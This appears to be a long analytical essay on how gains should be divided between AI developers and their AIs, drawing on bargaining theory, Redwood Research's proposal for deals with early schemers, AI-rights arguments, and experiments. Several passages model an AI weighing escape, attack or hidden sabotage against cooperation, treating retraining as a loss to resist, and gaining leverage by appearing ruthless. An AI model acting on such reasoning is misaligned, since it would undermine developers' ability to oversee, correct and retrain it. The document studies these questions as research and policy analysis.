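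The other test asks what the AI would want after neutral training, meaning training that nobody designed to weaken its bargaining position. This test covers new AIs as well as retrained ones, but ordinary training also affects attitudes to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A developer who wasn't thinking about bargaining would therefore still lower its AI's share by making it more risk-averse.

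*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes, while four frontier models grew more cautious as the stakes rose. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of a gamble's expected value for a certain payoff at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's figure rose from 10% to 24%. The models may have copied this pattern from human behaviour or acquired it in safety training. It looks even somewhat neutral only if they copied it from humans.

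The uncertainty about how risk-averse neutral training would make an AI may matter less than it seems. If the AI's utility has the power form described earlier, and it would give up 15% of the expected value of an even chance of 100 units or nothing to avoid the risk, Nash's solution gives it about 45 units. If it would give up 24%, it gets about 42. A risk-neutral AI would get 50, so the AI's share varies by at most about 8 units across these cases, whereas training it to have Forethought's example preferences would reduce its share by about 45.

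A developer could also agree on the AI's pay before deciding how to train it. Making the AI easier to satisfy would then not reduce what the developer owed, so the developer's remaining reasons for that training would be safety and usefulness. But the developer should not choose the starting figure alone.

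## Should humans take all that their bargaining position allows?

Under Nash's solution, the threat of retraining would let the developer take 85 of the 100 units. The objections so far have mostly been about fairness, but even a developer that cares only about itself may do better by taking less. Whether it would depends on what the AI could do besides refusing to work, and on how long the developer will remain the stronger side.

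### What the AI has to lose

The AI in the running example can only refuse to work. Suppose that it could also try to escape from the developer's control. Success would give it all 100 units. If it failed, the developer would delete it, leaving it at −60. An AI that expects a payoff of *v* from cooperating does better by trying to escape if its chance of success is above

(*v* + 60)/160

| What the AI expects if it cooperates | Its payoff | Chance of success above which it would try to escape |
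|---|---|---|
| half the output | 50 | 68.8% |
| Nash's split without the threat of retraining | 35 | 59.4% |
| Nash's split under the threat of retraining | 15 | 46.9% |
| no pay, but no retraining either | 0 | 37.5% |
| retraining once the job is done | −40 | 12.5% |
| deletion once the job is done | −60 | 0% |

Raising the AI's pay from 15 units to 50 costs the developer 35 units and raises the threshold by about 22 percentage points. If an AI expects to be retrained, convincing it that it will stay intact raises the threshold by 25 points, even if the developer pays it nothing. An AI becomes dangerous to bargain with mainly when it expects to lose everything anyway. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about criminal penalties, which can't deter a misaligned AI that already expects its owner to shut it down.

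This argument for softer terms has a limit. If the AI never has more than a 5% chance of escaping, 15 units deter it as well as 50 would, and a self-interested developer has no reason to offer more.

### The case for hard terms

Generous offers can encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. Transformer describes a hypothetical developer that pays an AI $5,000 for each verifiable piece of evidence of its past scheming. The AI could decide to scheme without getting caught, keep the evidence and sell it later. The developer could pay only for schemes that began before it announced the offer, but it would need a way to tell when they began.

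Paying AIs according to the danger they pose also rewards ruthlessness. Suppose two AIs each have a 10% chance of seizing 100 units, with nothing to lose by trying. One would try, and the other has scruples against it. A developer that pays each AI just enough that it doesn't regret cooperating owes the ruthless one 10 units and the scrupulous one almost nothing. An AI that foresaw this policy would have a reason to seem ruthless, or to become ruthless if it could change its own goals.

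The developer can also sometimes keep more by improving security than by offering the AI better terms. If the AI's chance of escaping were 50%, the developer would have to offer slightly more than 20 units to deter it. Monitoring that cut the chance to 45% would let the developer go back to offering 15, so it would be worthwhile if it used up less than 5 units.

These are good reasons not to pay AIs for being dangerous, but weaker reasons to underpay an AI for its work, because a higher wage for useful work doesn't reward threats. They are also reasons against any rule that gives a developer better terms for finding a more harmful way to retrain its AI.

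### What it costs to prepare threats

Parties often spend resources on acquiring threats, though most bargaining theory takes the available threats as given. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models how this spending depends on the rule for dividing the gains. In the model, two parties claim the same piece of land. Each also has land of its own and a fixed supply of labour, which it divides between producing a consumer good and making guns. They decide how many guns to make before they bargain and can't reverse the decision.

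If the two parties fight, the winner takes all the disputed land. A party's chance of winning rises with its own guns and falls with the other's. Each extra piece of land adds less output than the one before, so half the land for certain is worth more than an even chance of all of it. The parties therefore prefer to share the land, but their guns still affect how they divide it.

Anbarci and his co-authors compared the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with the two rules it lies between: equal gains, which gives both sides the same improvement over fighting, and equal sacrifice, which makes both give up the same amount from their claims. When the parties start with identical resources, they split the disputed land evenly under every rule, but they make the most guns under equal gains and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Both are therefore best off under equal sacrifice, because it leaves them the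 most labour for production.

Under equal gains, an extra gun reduces the surplus both parties share, but only the party that made it gets the benefit. Under equal sacrifice, a gun helps its owner only by lowering the most that the other party could claim, and it also lowers the owner's own claim.

A similar difference appears in the running example. Suppose the developer could spend 3 units in advance on a retraining method that would make the AI 50 units worse off instead of 40.

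| Rule for dividing the output | Developer's share before | Developer's share after | Net change after paying 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal gains (the same as Nash's solution here) | 85 | 90 | +2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 72.8 | 74.2 | −1.6 |
| equal sacrifice | 65 | 65 | −3 |

Only the equal-gains rule gives the developer a reason to acquire the harsher method. Acquiring it wastes 3 units and lowers the AI's share from 15 to 10. Under the equal-sacrifice rule, a threat that only harms the AI gains the developer nothing, because the developer could already claim all 100 units.

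However, the three rules give different incentives to prepare threats here only because the AI has nothing of its own to hand over. In the model with land, the incentives differ because of diminishing returns. Anbarci and colleagues proved their ranking only for identical parties. In their simulations, equal sacrifice remained better for both parties unless the parties differed substantially. When they did, sometimes no rule was best for both, though neither of the other two rules ever was. They examined Nash's solution only by simulation, and it behaved more like Kalai–Smorodinsky than like the other two.

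A developer and its AI are far from identical. The developer would lose 20 units by switching from equal gains to equal sacrifice, far more than the 3 it might save on threats. The result therefore gives a dominant developer little reason to change the rule, but it becomes more relevant if AIs become as capable of harm as people are. Anbarci and colleagues think it may also explain why diplomats condemn threats while the governments they represent keep armies. A norm against using threats to set terms can reduce spending on weapons even if nobody disarms.

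### Replacing one fight with many trades

Salib and Goldstein want to give humans and AIs something to lose by fighting. In their model of the current legal situation, each side can either attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone.

| | If the other side attacks | If the other side does not |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from attacking | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Payoff from not attacking | 0 | 3,000 |

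Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. Each then gets 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A law against deleting or retraining AIs may not solve the problem. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans respond to such a law by exploiting AIs instead. Humans get 3,500 and AIs that obey get 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 the AIs would get by fighting. But AIs obey only if they get more than 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone only if humans get more than 3,000. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to meet both conditions. Humans would also take a risk if they stopped exploiting AIs, because the AIs could then get 5,000 by attacking them. And since the law costs humans money, AIs may expect them to repeal it.

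Contracts avoid this last problem by benefiting both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each such trade raises both sides' payoffs from 1 to 3. Courts can enforce small deals like this, but no court would survive to enforce a promise not to destroy humanity. The two sides can also trade repeatedly, while a successful attack ends the relationship. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

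Mutual attack remains stable even then, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting AIs rights early, while humans could still make them work without pay. Humans would lose a lot by giving up that advantage, so doing it would show their intention to trade more convincingly than a promise would.

The figure of 1,667 assumes that a trade in the distant future matters as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally only increase the number of trades needed, but with a large enough discount the argument fails. If each trade counts for 0.06% less than the one before, perhaps because something might end the relationship, an endless series of trades that each pay 3 is worth only 5,000. At any higher discount, attacking a side that wants to trade is always better.

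Discounting also limits how hard either side can bargain. Each trade gives the two sides 6 in total. At a discount of 0.03% per trade, a side needs at least 1.5 from each trade to prefer trading to attacking, so humans could take up to 4.5. At 0.06%, each side needs 3, so only an even split keeps both from attacking. Humans can therefore take much more than half without provoking an attack if both sides expect a long relationship, but less if either side expects it to end soon.

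Salib and Goldstein don't say how the two sides should divide the gains. The even split in their model comes from the price they chose for the example. Elsewhere, they imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects 40% from fighting, which leaves 20% to bargain over. The AI's share of a settlement would still depend on its strength. If its chance of winning were 10%, it would expect 8% from fighting and might settle for anything between 8% and 28%.

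Their proposal would change the starting point, though. It would let AIs sue people who damage them or their property, because offers to an AI that people may freely destroy would resemble threats. If this right covered both deletion and retraining, Nash's split would change from 85/15 to 65/35, as it does under Gauthier's proviso. Salib and Goldstein compare AIs without such rights to merchants in Portugal under the Inquisition, which confiscated its victims' assets and so concentrated on the wealthiest Jewish merchants. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they couldn't recover a debt from someone the Inquisition had imprisoned.

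### If the AI becomes the stronger side

Humans may not always be the ones deciding how hard to bargain. Mohseni examines what happens when AI becomes far more capable, comparing the disagreement point with what each side would have without the other (the no-interaction baseline). For humans, this baseline is their situation before AI.

Suppose humans had 30 units before AI arrived. If talks fail, a powerful AI will outbid them for land and energy, leaving them with 5 units and itself with 85. If the two sides can produce 100 units by agreeing, Nash's solution gives humans 10 and the AI 90. Each side gets 5 more than it would without a deal, so both accept, but humans end up with 20 fewer units than they had before AI.

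Mohseni's main theorem shows when humans can avoid this without relying on the AI's goodwill. An AI that doesn't care about humans will give them resources only for what they contribute or to avoid the harm they could do. For it to accept a deal that leaves humans better off than before AI, they must satisfy

*x* < (1 − θ) + γ

Here *x* is the share of all resources that would make humans as well off as they were before AI. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could produce without human help. The last term, γ, is the loss that humans could inflict if talks failed, as a fraction of the AI's maximum output. In the next table, *x* is 20%, and humans could do their work with a smaller share.

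| Output that depends on humans | Output that humans could destroy | Most the AI would give them | Can humans be better off than before AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 30% | yes |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | no |
| 10% | 15% | 25% | yes, but the AI would prefer a world without humans |
| 10% | 1.5% | 11.5% | no |

The change from the third row to the fourth could occur if the AI became ten times as productive while humans could still do only the same amount of damage. The value of the human contribution depends on whether the AI can replace human help. Greater capability does not weaken that contribution in the same way, because it raises the AI's output equally with and without human help.

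Even humans who satisfy the condition may do badly. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will give them only enough to keep them working or what they would get if talks failed, whichever is more. If the AI can buy the same help from several groups, each group gets only what it would have without a deal, like the nine interchangeable copies that compete for one job.

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful that trade can last. They point out that an AI may be better than humans at every task and still hire them if its own time is better spent elsewhere. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need AI chips to live. But an AI short of energy might prefer to take the energy that keeps people alive. Mohseni agrees that such trade is possible, but replies that human work must also be worth more than the share humans need. On this view, once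 the gains from trade disappear, legal rights can preserve the relationship only if someone can still enforce the law. If another AI enforces it, people depend on how much that AI cares about them.

Taking an extra 20 units from today's AIs while humans are stronger would do little to protect people from later AIs that don't need them. Mohseni instead recommends using the time to find ways to bind AIs to future terms, while humans can still halt the development of more independent systems. Without such commitments, humans might halt a development that could have benefited both sides, because the AI cannot commit to sharing the gains once it is stronger.

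Some people also hope that treating AIs well now will lead powerful AIs to treat humans well in return. In Mohseni's model, an AI that cares nothing for humans has no reason to do so once it no longer needs them. Good treatment now could help only if AIs had come to care somewhat about people or about keeping to shared rules.

### What developers might offer

Most proposals for paying AIs concern systems that are still much weaker than people. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned AIs that secretly undermine safety work but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. It proposes paying them to reveal their misalignment, stop sabotaging research and report security flaws.

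The payment would be a donation to a foundation, reserved for that AI's interests. AIs can't legally hold property, so trustees would act for them. The trustees would refuse to fund anything illegal or dangerous. The AI could spend some of the money once the developer had verified part of its work. Most would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. This arrangement would suit only AIs that are willing to wait for most of their payment.

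An early AI has several reasons to accept a deal with humans. More capable systems will probably replace it, and they may not share its goals. It could secretly help a successor take over, but it can't negotiate with a system that doesn't exist yet, whereas humans can make it an offer now. Even an AI that values every unit of resources equally might therefore do better by helping people than by helping its successor.

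Redwood's proposal treats the size of the payment as a bargaining problem in which neither side knows everything about the other. The most a developer should be willing to pay depends on how much the AI can reduce the risk from later systems, and on whether another AI would do the same for less. If the AI gets diminishing returns from payment, like the risk-averse AIs that Forethought recommends, the developer may need to pay far less than that maximum. This is a sensible way to set a budget, but it lets the developer keep nearly all of the gain.

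Redwood Research also suggests that the two sides could leave the exact terms to a later superintelligent AI, which would apply an idealised bargaining procedure. An AI deciding whether to confess would want to know whether that procedure assumed it would be left idle or retrained if there were no deal, since under Nash's solution that difference alone would change its share from 50 units to 15.

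### Promises that an AI could believe

An AI that confesses to being misaligned gives up its secret before it receives most of its payment, and gives the developer a reason to retrain it. Suppose an AI that would otherwise stay idle is offered 35 units to confess. If the developer then retrained it, and the AI valued that loss at 40 units, it would end up at −5 even if it were paid in full. If it expected retraining and saw only an even chance of payment, the offer would have to be more than 80 units. But if the developer could convince it that no retraining would follow, a small payment might be enough. Here too, the developer's power to retrain means it has to offer more to get a deal, although the same power helps it when the output is divided.

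Developers also have a record of deceiving AIs. According to Transformer, safety tests often place models in invented situations without telling them, which gives a model reason to suspect that an offer is another test. The developer can also erase the AI's memory of a negotiation but keep what the developer learned from it. Redwood Research therefore suggests compensating AIs for the risk of entering talks.

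One way to build trust is to keep promises that are easy to keep. After the test in which Claude 3 Opus could object to tasks, Greenblatt and Fish donated the $4,000 they had offered. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research, with Mia Taylor and Max Dalton of Forethought, goes further and proposes that developers adopt formal honesty policies. A special tag would mark genuine situations and offers, and developers would compensate AIs they had deceived in safety tests. For this to work, developers could never use the tag in a deceptive test, however useful the test might be. They could still run deceptive tests without the tag.

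Developers can also limit what they may do to an AI. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers future models with significant internal use. Anthropic said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they had about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

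Such a commitment restricts deletion, but the developer can still leave the model idle, copy it, or store the original weights and retrain a copy. In the running example, giving up deletion alone would leave Nash's split at 85/15, because retraining is the developer's best threat. Preservation would help the AI more if it also made retraining less harmful. For example, if the chance that someone would later run the original reduced the AI's loss from retraining from 40 to 20, the split would become 75/25. But an AI that wants to finish a particular project may gain little from being stored if the project fails in the meantime.

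Preserving weights also makes delayed payment more practical. If a developer saves an AI's weights and records of its conduct, people can later check whether it kept its side of a deal, and could run it again to ask how it wants to use what they owe it.

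## What experiments show about dividing gains with AI

Under the threat of retraining, Nash's solution gives the developer 85 units and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 72.8. People who bargain in laboratories rarely follow either formula. They tend to split money equally when they can see what each side will earn, and they give less to partners they believe to be AIs. These experiments test how well the solutions predict behaviour and show which features of a deal people respond to, but they can't settle what is fair.

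### Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal shares

In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) had 210 people in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students, bargain in pairs over 150 virtual hens. Each hen laid one or two eggs, which its owner sold for a cent or a yen apiece. Each pair had five minutes to chat and make proposals, and an on-screen calculator showed what any division would pay each player. If they failed to agree, each player got a fixed number of hens. The experiment had 12 versions with different fallbacks, egg yields and taxes.

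The pairs agreed 86% of the time, most often on equal money for both. On average, the deal-me-out rule came closest to the agreements. Under this rule, the two sides split the money equally unless that would leave one side with less than its fallback. That side then gets exactly its fallback and the other takes the rest. The outside-option principle leads to the same shares when both sides are equally patient.

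| Rule | Hens, with fallbacks of 90 and 30 | Running example, another system worth 30 | Running example, another system worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal division | 75/75 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| deal-me-out | 90/60 | 50/50 | 60/40 |
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky | 105/45 | 65/35 | 80/20 |

Some players even accepted less than they would have had without a deal. In one version, a player whose hens laid two eggs each would have earned 180 by walking away but 100 from an equal split of the money. Only 48% of the agreements in that version left both players at least as well off as no deal. But equal splits became rare when they would have cost the stronger player 62% or more of her fallback.

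In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the player with the lower fallback refused to earn less than her partner, even when the partner's first offer would have left her better off than no deal. Gauthier's critics doubted that self-interested parties would hold out for fair terms at their own expense. These players did hold out, but they may have cared about fairness or status as well as money.

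An even split gives the developer 20 units more than retraining would, so under deal-me-out the threat of retraining would not change the 50/50 split. The experiment is good evidence that neither solution predicts well how strangers divide small sums, but it is weaker evidence about a developer and its AI. Chance decided which player had the better farm, whereas a developer may feel entitled to more because it built the AI. Retraining and deletion are also such powerful threats in Nash's theory because they would leave the AI with less than nothing, and neither player in the experiment could make a threat like that.

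The players also departed from an axiom that the two solutions share, that the units of anyone's utility shouldn't matter. Suppose one player's hens lay two eggs each, the other's lay one, and both have a fallback of 30 hens. Both solutions give each player 75 hens, so one earns twice as much as the other. Real players tended to give more hens to the less productive farm. They could do this because they saw both incomes in the same currency. A developer and an AI that valued computing time differently would find it harder to say what an equal split was.

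Other experiments have tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom on which Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky disagree. *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) describes a 1975 test by Nydegger and Owen that closely resembles the law capping the AI's share. Pairs divided a dollar, but one player could receive no more than 60 cents. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give that player 37.5 cents. The pairs split the dollar equally, as Nash's solution predicts, but a preference for equal splits could also explain this result.

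Galeotti and colleagues used choices in which the equal contract often paid less in total than the others. Their 112 subjects, working in pairs, had two minutes to agree on one of two or three contracts, and earned nothing if they failed. For example, one contract might give each player 50 points, while another gave one player 40 and the other 240. In most situations, more pairs chose the equal contract when there were two unequal contracts than when there was one. The independence axiom rules this out, because removing a contract that nobody would have chosen should not affect which contract is chosen. The equal contract apparently looked better as a compromise between two extremes.

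This supports the objection that splits favouring the AI could be worth something to it even if it never receives them. But the evidence is mixed, since Navarro and Veszteg found that their data fitted both the independence axiom and monotonicity. Galeotti and colleagues observed a compromise effect, but this doesn't show that people follow the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because neither solution could explain all their results.

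### Do outside options change the shares?

*An Outside Option Experiment* supported the outside-option principle, but a later experiment, Kahn and Murnighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. It varied the outside options along with the cost of delay, the chance that talks would end and who moved first. Players often wasted some of the possible gains. Those without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference.

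Together, the two experiments moderately support the view that the 30 units from another system should not automatically raise the developer's share from 50 to 65. They give little reason to trust any exact figure. The hen experiment can't settle the matter because players received the same fallback whether time ran out or one of them quit, so it did not separate what a party gets when talks break down from what it can get by leaving.

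### When people think a partner is an AI

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested whether people offer an AI worse terms when its position is no weaker than anyone else's. They analysed the choices of 2,234 participants in the United States, who bargained online in groups of three. Each group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could impose a division by agreeing on it for ten seconds. A point was worth 25.5p at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each player received a bonus based on one round picked at random.

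The screen labelled each opponent as Human or AI, but every player was a person. Players didn't know their own labels, so they couldn't adjust their demands to them. The three positions were otherwise identical, so any rule that treats identical positions alike, including the Shapley value, would give each player four points on average.

| In groups with both labels | Players labelled AI | Players labelled Human |
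|---|---|---|
| average payoff per round | £0.725 | £0.879 |
| rounds in which the player was part of the agreement | 83.5% | 88.2% |
| average payoff when part of the agreement | £0.873 | £0.996 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to worse terms and 29% to exclusion. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, women earned less than men mostly because other players excluded them.

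The gap appeared in the first proposals. Players who faced one opponent of each kind offered about 3.3 points to the one labelled Human and about 2.5 to the one labelled AI. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds, and it was nearly twice as large in groups where two of the three players had the Human label.

Even when all three players accepted the agreement, those labelled AI earned about 12p less. In two-player deals, by contrast, players kept 5.4 points on average when their partner was labelled AI and 5.3 when the partner was labelled Human, a difference that could be due to chance.

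This matters for the argument that consent makes terms acceptable, since all three players can agree to a division that gives one of them less because of a label unrelated to that player's contribution. A regulator that checked only whether AIs took part in deals and agreed to them would miss most of the gap. In the running example, the same ratio of payoffs would turn an even split into about 55/45. This change is small compared with the 35 units that the threat of retraining moves under Nash's solution, but it arises without any threat.

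The experiment doesn't show why people offered less. They may have expected an AI to accept a lower offer, which would be prudent bargaining, or they may have thought an AI's payoff mattered less. Someone who shares with AIs out of concern for them would object more to the second reason.

The gap might also have depended on who people thought would get the money. The instructions told some groups that AI players acted independently and told others that they acted for people who had delegated their decisions. The gap was £0.160 per round when the AI players were described as independent and £0.148 when they were described as acting for people. The results don't quite rule out a modest effect of the description, but acting for a person did little to narrow the gap. If AIs bargain for people, the people they represent may receive less money as a result.

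No AI took part, so the experiment is evidence about how people treat a supposed AI, but not about what a real one would offer, refuse or accept. Only 9% of participants said afterwards that they had doubted the labels. Players could leave a supposed AI out of a deal, but unlike a developer, they couldn't copy, retrain or delete it. Some people dropped out before the end, and if dropout was more common in groups with particular labels, the true gap could be larger or smaller.

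### What people call exploitation

Philosophers disagree about whether exploitation consists in unequal shares, domination, neglect of basic needs or profit from an earlier injustice. In *What exploitation is*, a study for the *American Journal of Political Science*, Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues asked roughly 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public how they use the word. Participants read short stories about people buying and selling mugs and rated each from 0 ("not at all exploitative") to 100 ("maximally exploitative"), giving more than 23,000 ratings in total.

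According to the study's registration, *How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* (Ferguson, 2022), participants rated stories from a set of 31. Everyone first read the same two, in random order, and then a random selection of the others. Members of the public rated ten stories each, and philosophers could rate ten more. The stories varied in how equally the two sides gained and in whether one side used its power. Some also mentioned bad luck, unmet needs, disrespect or an unjust source of power. The goods were always mugs, so participants' opinions about sweatshops or rents could not easily affect the ratings.

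When both sides gained equally and neither had special power, the vast majority of participants rated the trade zero. Ratings rose if one side gained more or if one side had a monopoly. When both were true, ratings rose by more than the sum of the two separate increases. They were especially high when the power came from an injustice. Disrespect and bad luck had much weaker effects. Philosophers and the public largely agreed, though philosophers gave slightly more weight to power and the public gave more to unequal outcomes and disrespect. *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (2026), a Jacobin article by members of the research team, adds that participants on the left and the right also shared this understanding.

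This is fairly strong evidence that no single-factor theory captures the ordinary meaning of "exploitation". Since a monopoly raised ratings by itself, people partly agree with Vrousalis that power matters even when the shares are equal. But inequality also raised ratings by itself, which a pure domination theory doesn't explain. Steiner's view that exploitation requires an earlier injustice fits less well, because people found trades exploitative without one, though injustice made them seem worse. Ferguson and colleagues also conclude that unmet needs aggravate exploitation, which partly supports Sample and Snyder.

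The 85/15 split combines the two main factors, since the shares are unequal and the AI can deal only with its developer. If people judged AIs' deals as they judge mug sellers' deals, they would probably call the split exploitative, and more so if they thought the developer had no right to retrain the AI. But nobody in the study rated a deal with an AI, and many people may doubt that an AI can be exploited at all. The study also doesn't test the non-worseness claim, because participants rated how exploitative a trade was, and a person can find a trade highly exploitative but still think it better than no trade.

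### How language models bargain

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people and language models played the same trading game. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. Everyone valued green chips at 50 cents, but each player had a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for every other colour. If one player valued a blue chip at 20 cents and another valued it at 90, both could gain if the first gave the second a blue chip for a green one. Each player proposed three trades, and the other two could accept or refuse.

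The researchers ran the game with 216 people and repeated it from the same starting positions with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also wrote a program that estimated the other players' values from their decisions and proposed the trade it expected to gain most from. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and the language models up to 62%. The program did best, with 74% to 80% across the versions, although the other players often rejected its aggressive offers.

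People and GPT-4o did about equally well but traded differently. People proposed trades that looked fair, but other people often turned them down. GPT-4o proposed cautious trades that left a good part of the gain to the other side, and other copies of it accepted most of them. A model that concedes this readily resembles the broadly compliant party that Gauthier thought others would take advantage of. However, people traded only with people and GPT-4o only with copies of itself, so the study doesn't show what happens when a tough human bargains with an accommodating model. Both models date from May 2024 and are far behind current ones.

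A model's bargaining also depends on how people set it up. Qian and colleagues found that the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash could not reliably propose valid trades in their game. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) built a set of prompts around the same model, and the model then outperformed human traders. They offered 243 people the model's help in three forms: an advisor that suggested trades, a coach that commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate that traded for the player.

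Participants liked the advisor best (44%, against 19% for the delegate), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gain. With the advisor or coach, players often changed or ignored good suggestions. The delegates also raised the gains of players who weren't using one by 21.6%. These results show that an AI can enlarge the surplus for everyone, but they bear only indirectly on how to divide it, since a developer and an AI could accept them and still disagree over who should get the increase.

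In both experiments, the models pursued payoffs the researchers had assigned them. The results are therefore evidence of the models' bargaining skill and style, but very weak evidence of what an AI would demand when pursuing its own goals.

### Offers and threats made to models

Offering Claude 3 Opus money changed its behavior no more than promising it a hearing did, so it is unclear how much offers of pay affect what models do. The test covered only one old model and modest sums.

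Models' responses to threats are also hard to interpret. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 101 situations in which someone threatens a person or business and the model must choose whether to give in. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a place in its directory.

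In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, and even strong models often gave in to these as readily as to real threats. The researchers had to write longer instructions to get varied and sensible responses before they could begin the main experiment. This behaviour makes it harder to infer an AI's preferences from what it does. An AI that accepts 15 units under the threat of retraining may do so because retraining conflicts with its goals, or because it has learned that people usually comply with threats.

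The main experiment tested whether training or instructions could make a model respond to threats in a chosen way. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that makes an agent mind a harmless event as much as a harmful one. The restaurant owner's AI might mind the company burning its own money as much as the rumours. The company can then threaten to burn money instead, with the same chance of success. If the AI refuses and the company carries out its threat, the owner loses nothing.

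Oesterheld and colleagues tried several ways of giving models this goal:

- They explained the idea in the instructions.
- They trained GPT-3.5 on examples in which it responded to threats of burning money as it would to ordinary threats.
- They had a model work in three separate steps, in which it first checked for a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the equivalent ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

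Training worked best and the three-step method came a close second, while instructions alone did much worse. The researchers also checked whether the new goal affected other decisions, using 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices there by roughly 1–5%, and training changed them by about 9%. The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and gave the models only two responses to choose from, so they show that the idea can work in simple cases. In a real negotiation, an AI could also make a counter-offer or try to reduce the damage, and it would be harder to say which response to a harmless threat was equivalent to a given response to a harmful one.

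Surrogate goals would reduce the harm from failed talks without changing the division. Suppose the AI in the running example minded some harmless act as much as it minds retraining, and the act was also worth 30 units to the developer. The disagreement point would still be (30, −40), so Nash's solution would still give the developer 85 units. But if talks failed, the AI would keep its original goals. This would protect the AI only if the developer believed that it really minded the harmless act, and threatened that act instead of retraining.

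The experiment is also fairly good evidence that training can control how a model reacts to threats, at least in simple cases. A developer could use similar methods to make its AI give in more easily, just as it could train the AI to want less. If the AI then gave in to a threat from the developer, that would show little about the strength of its position, because the developer would have trained it to respond that way beforehand.
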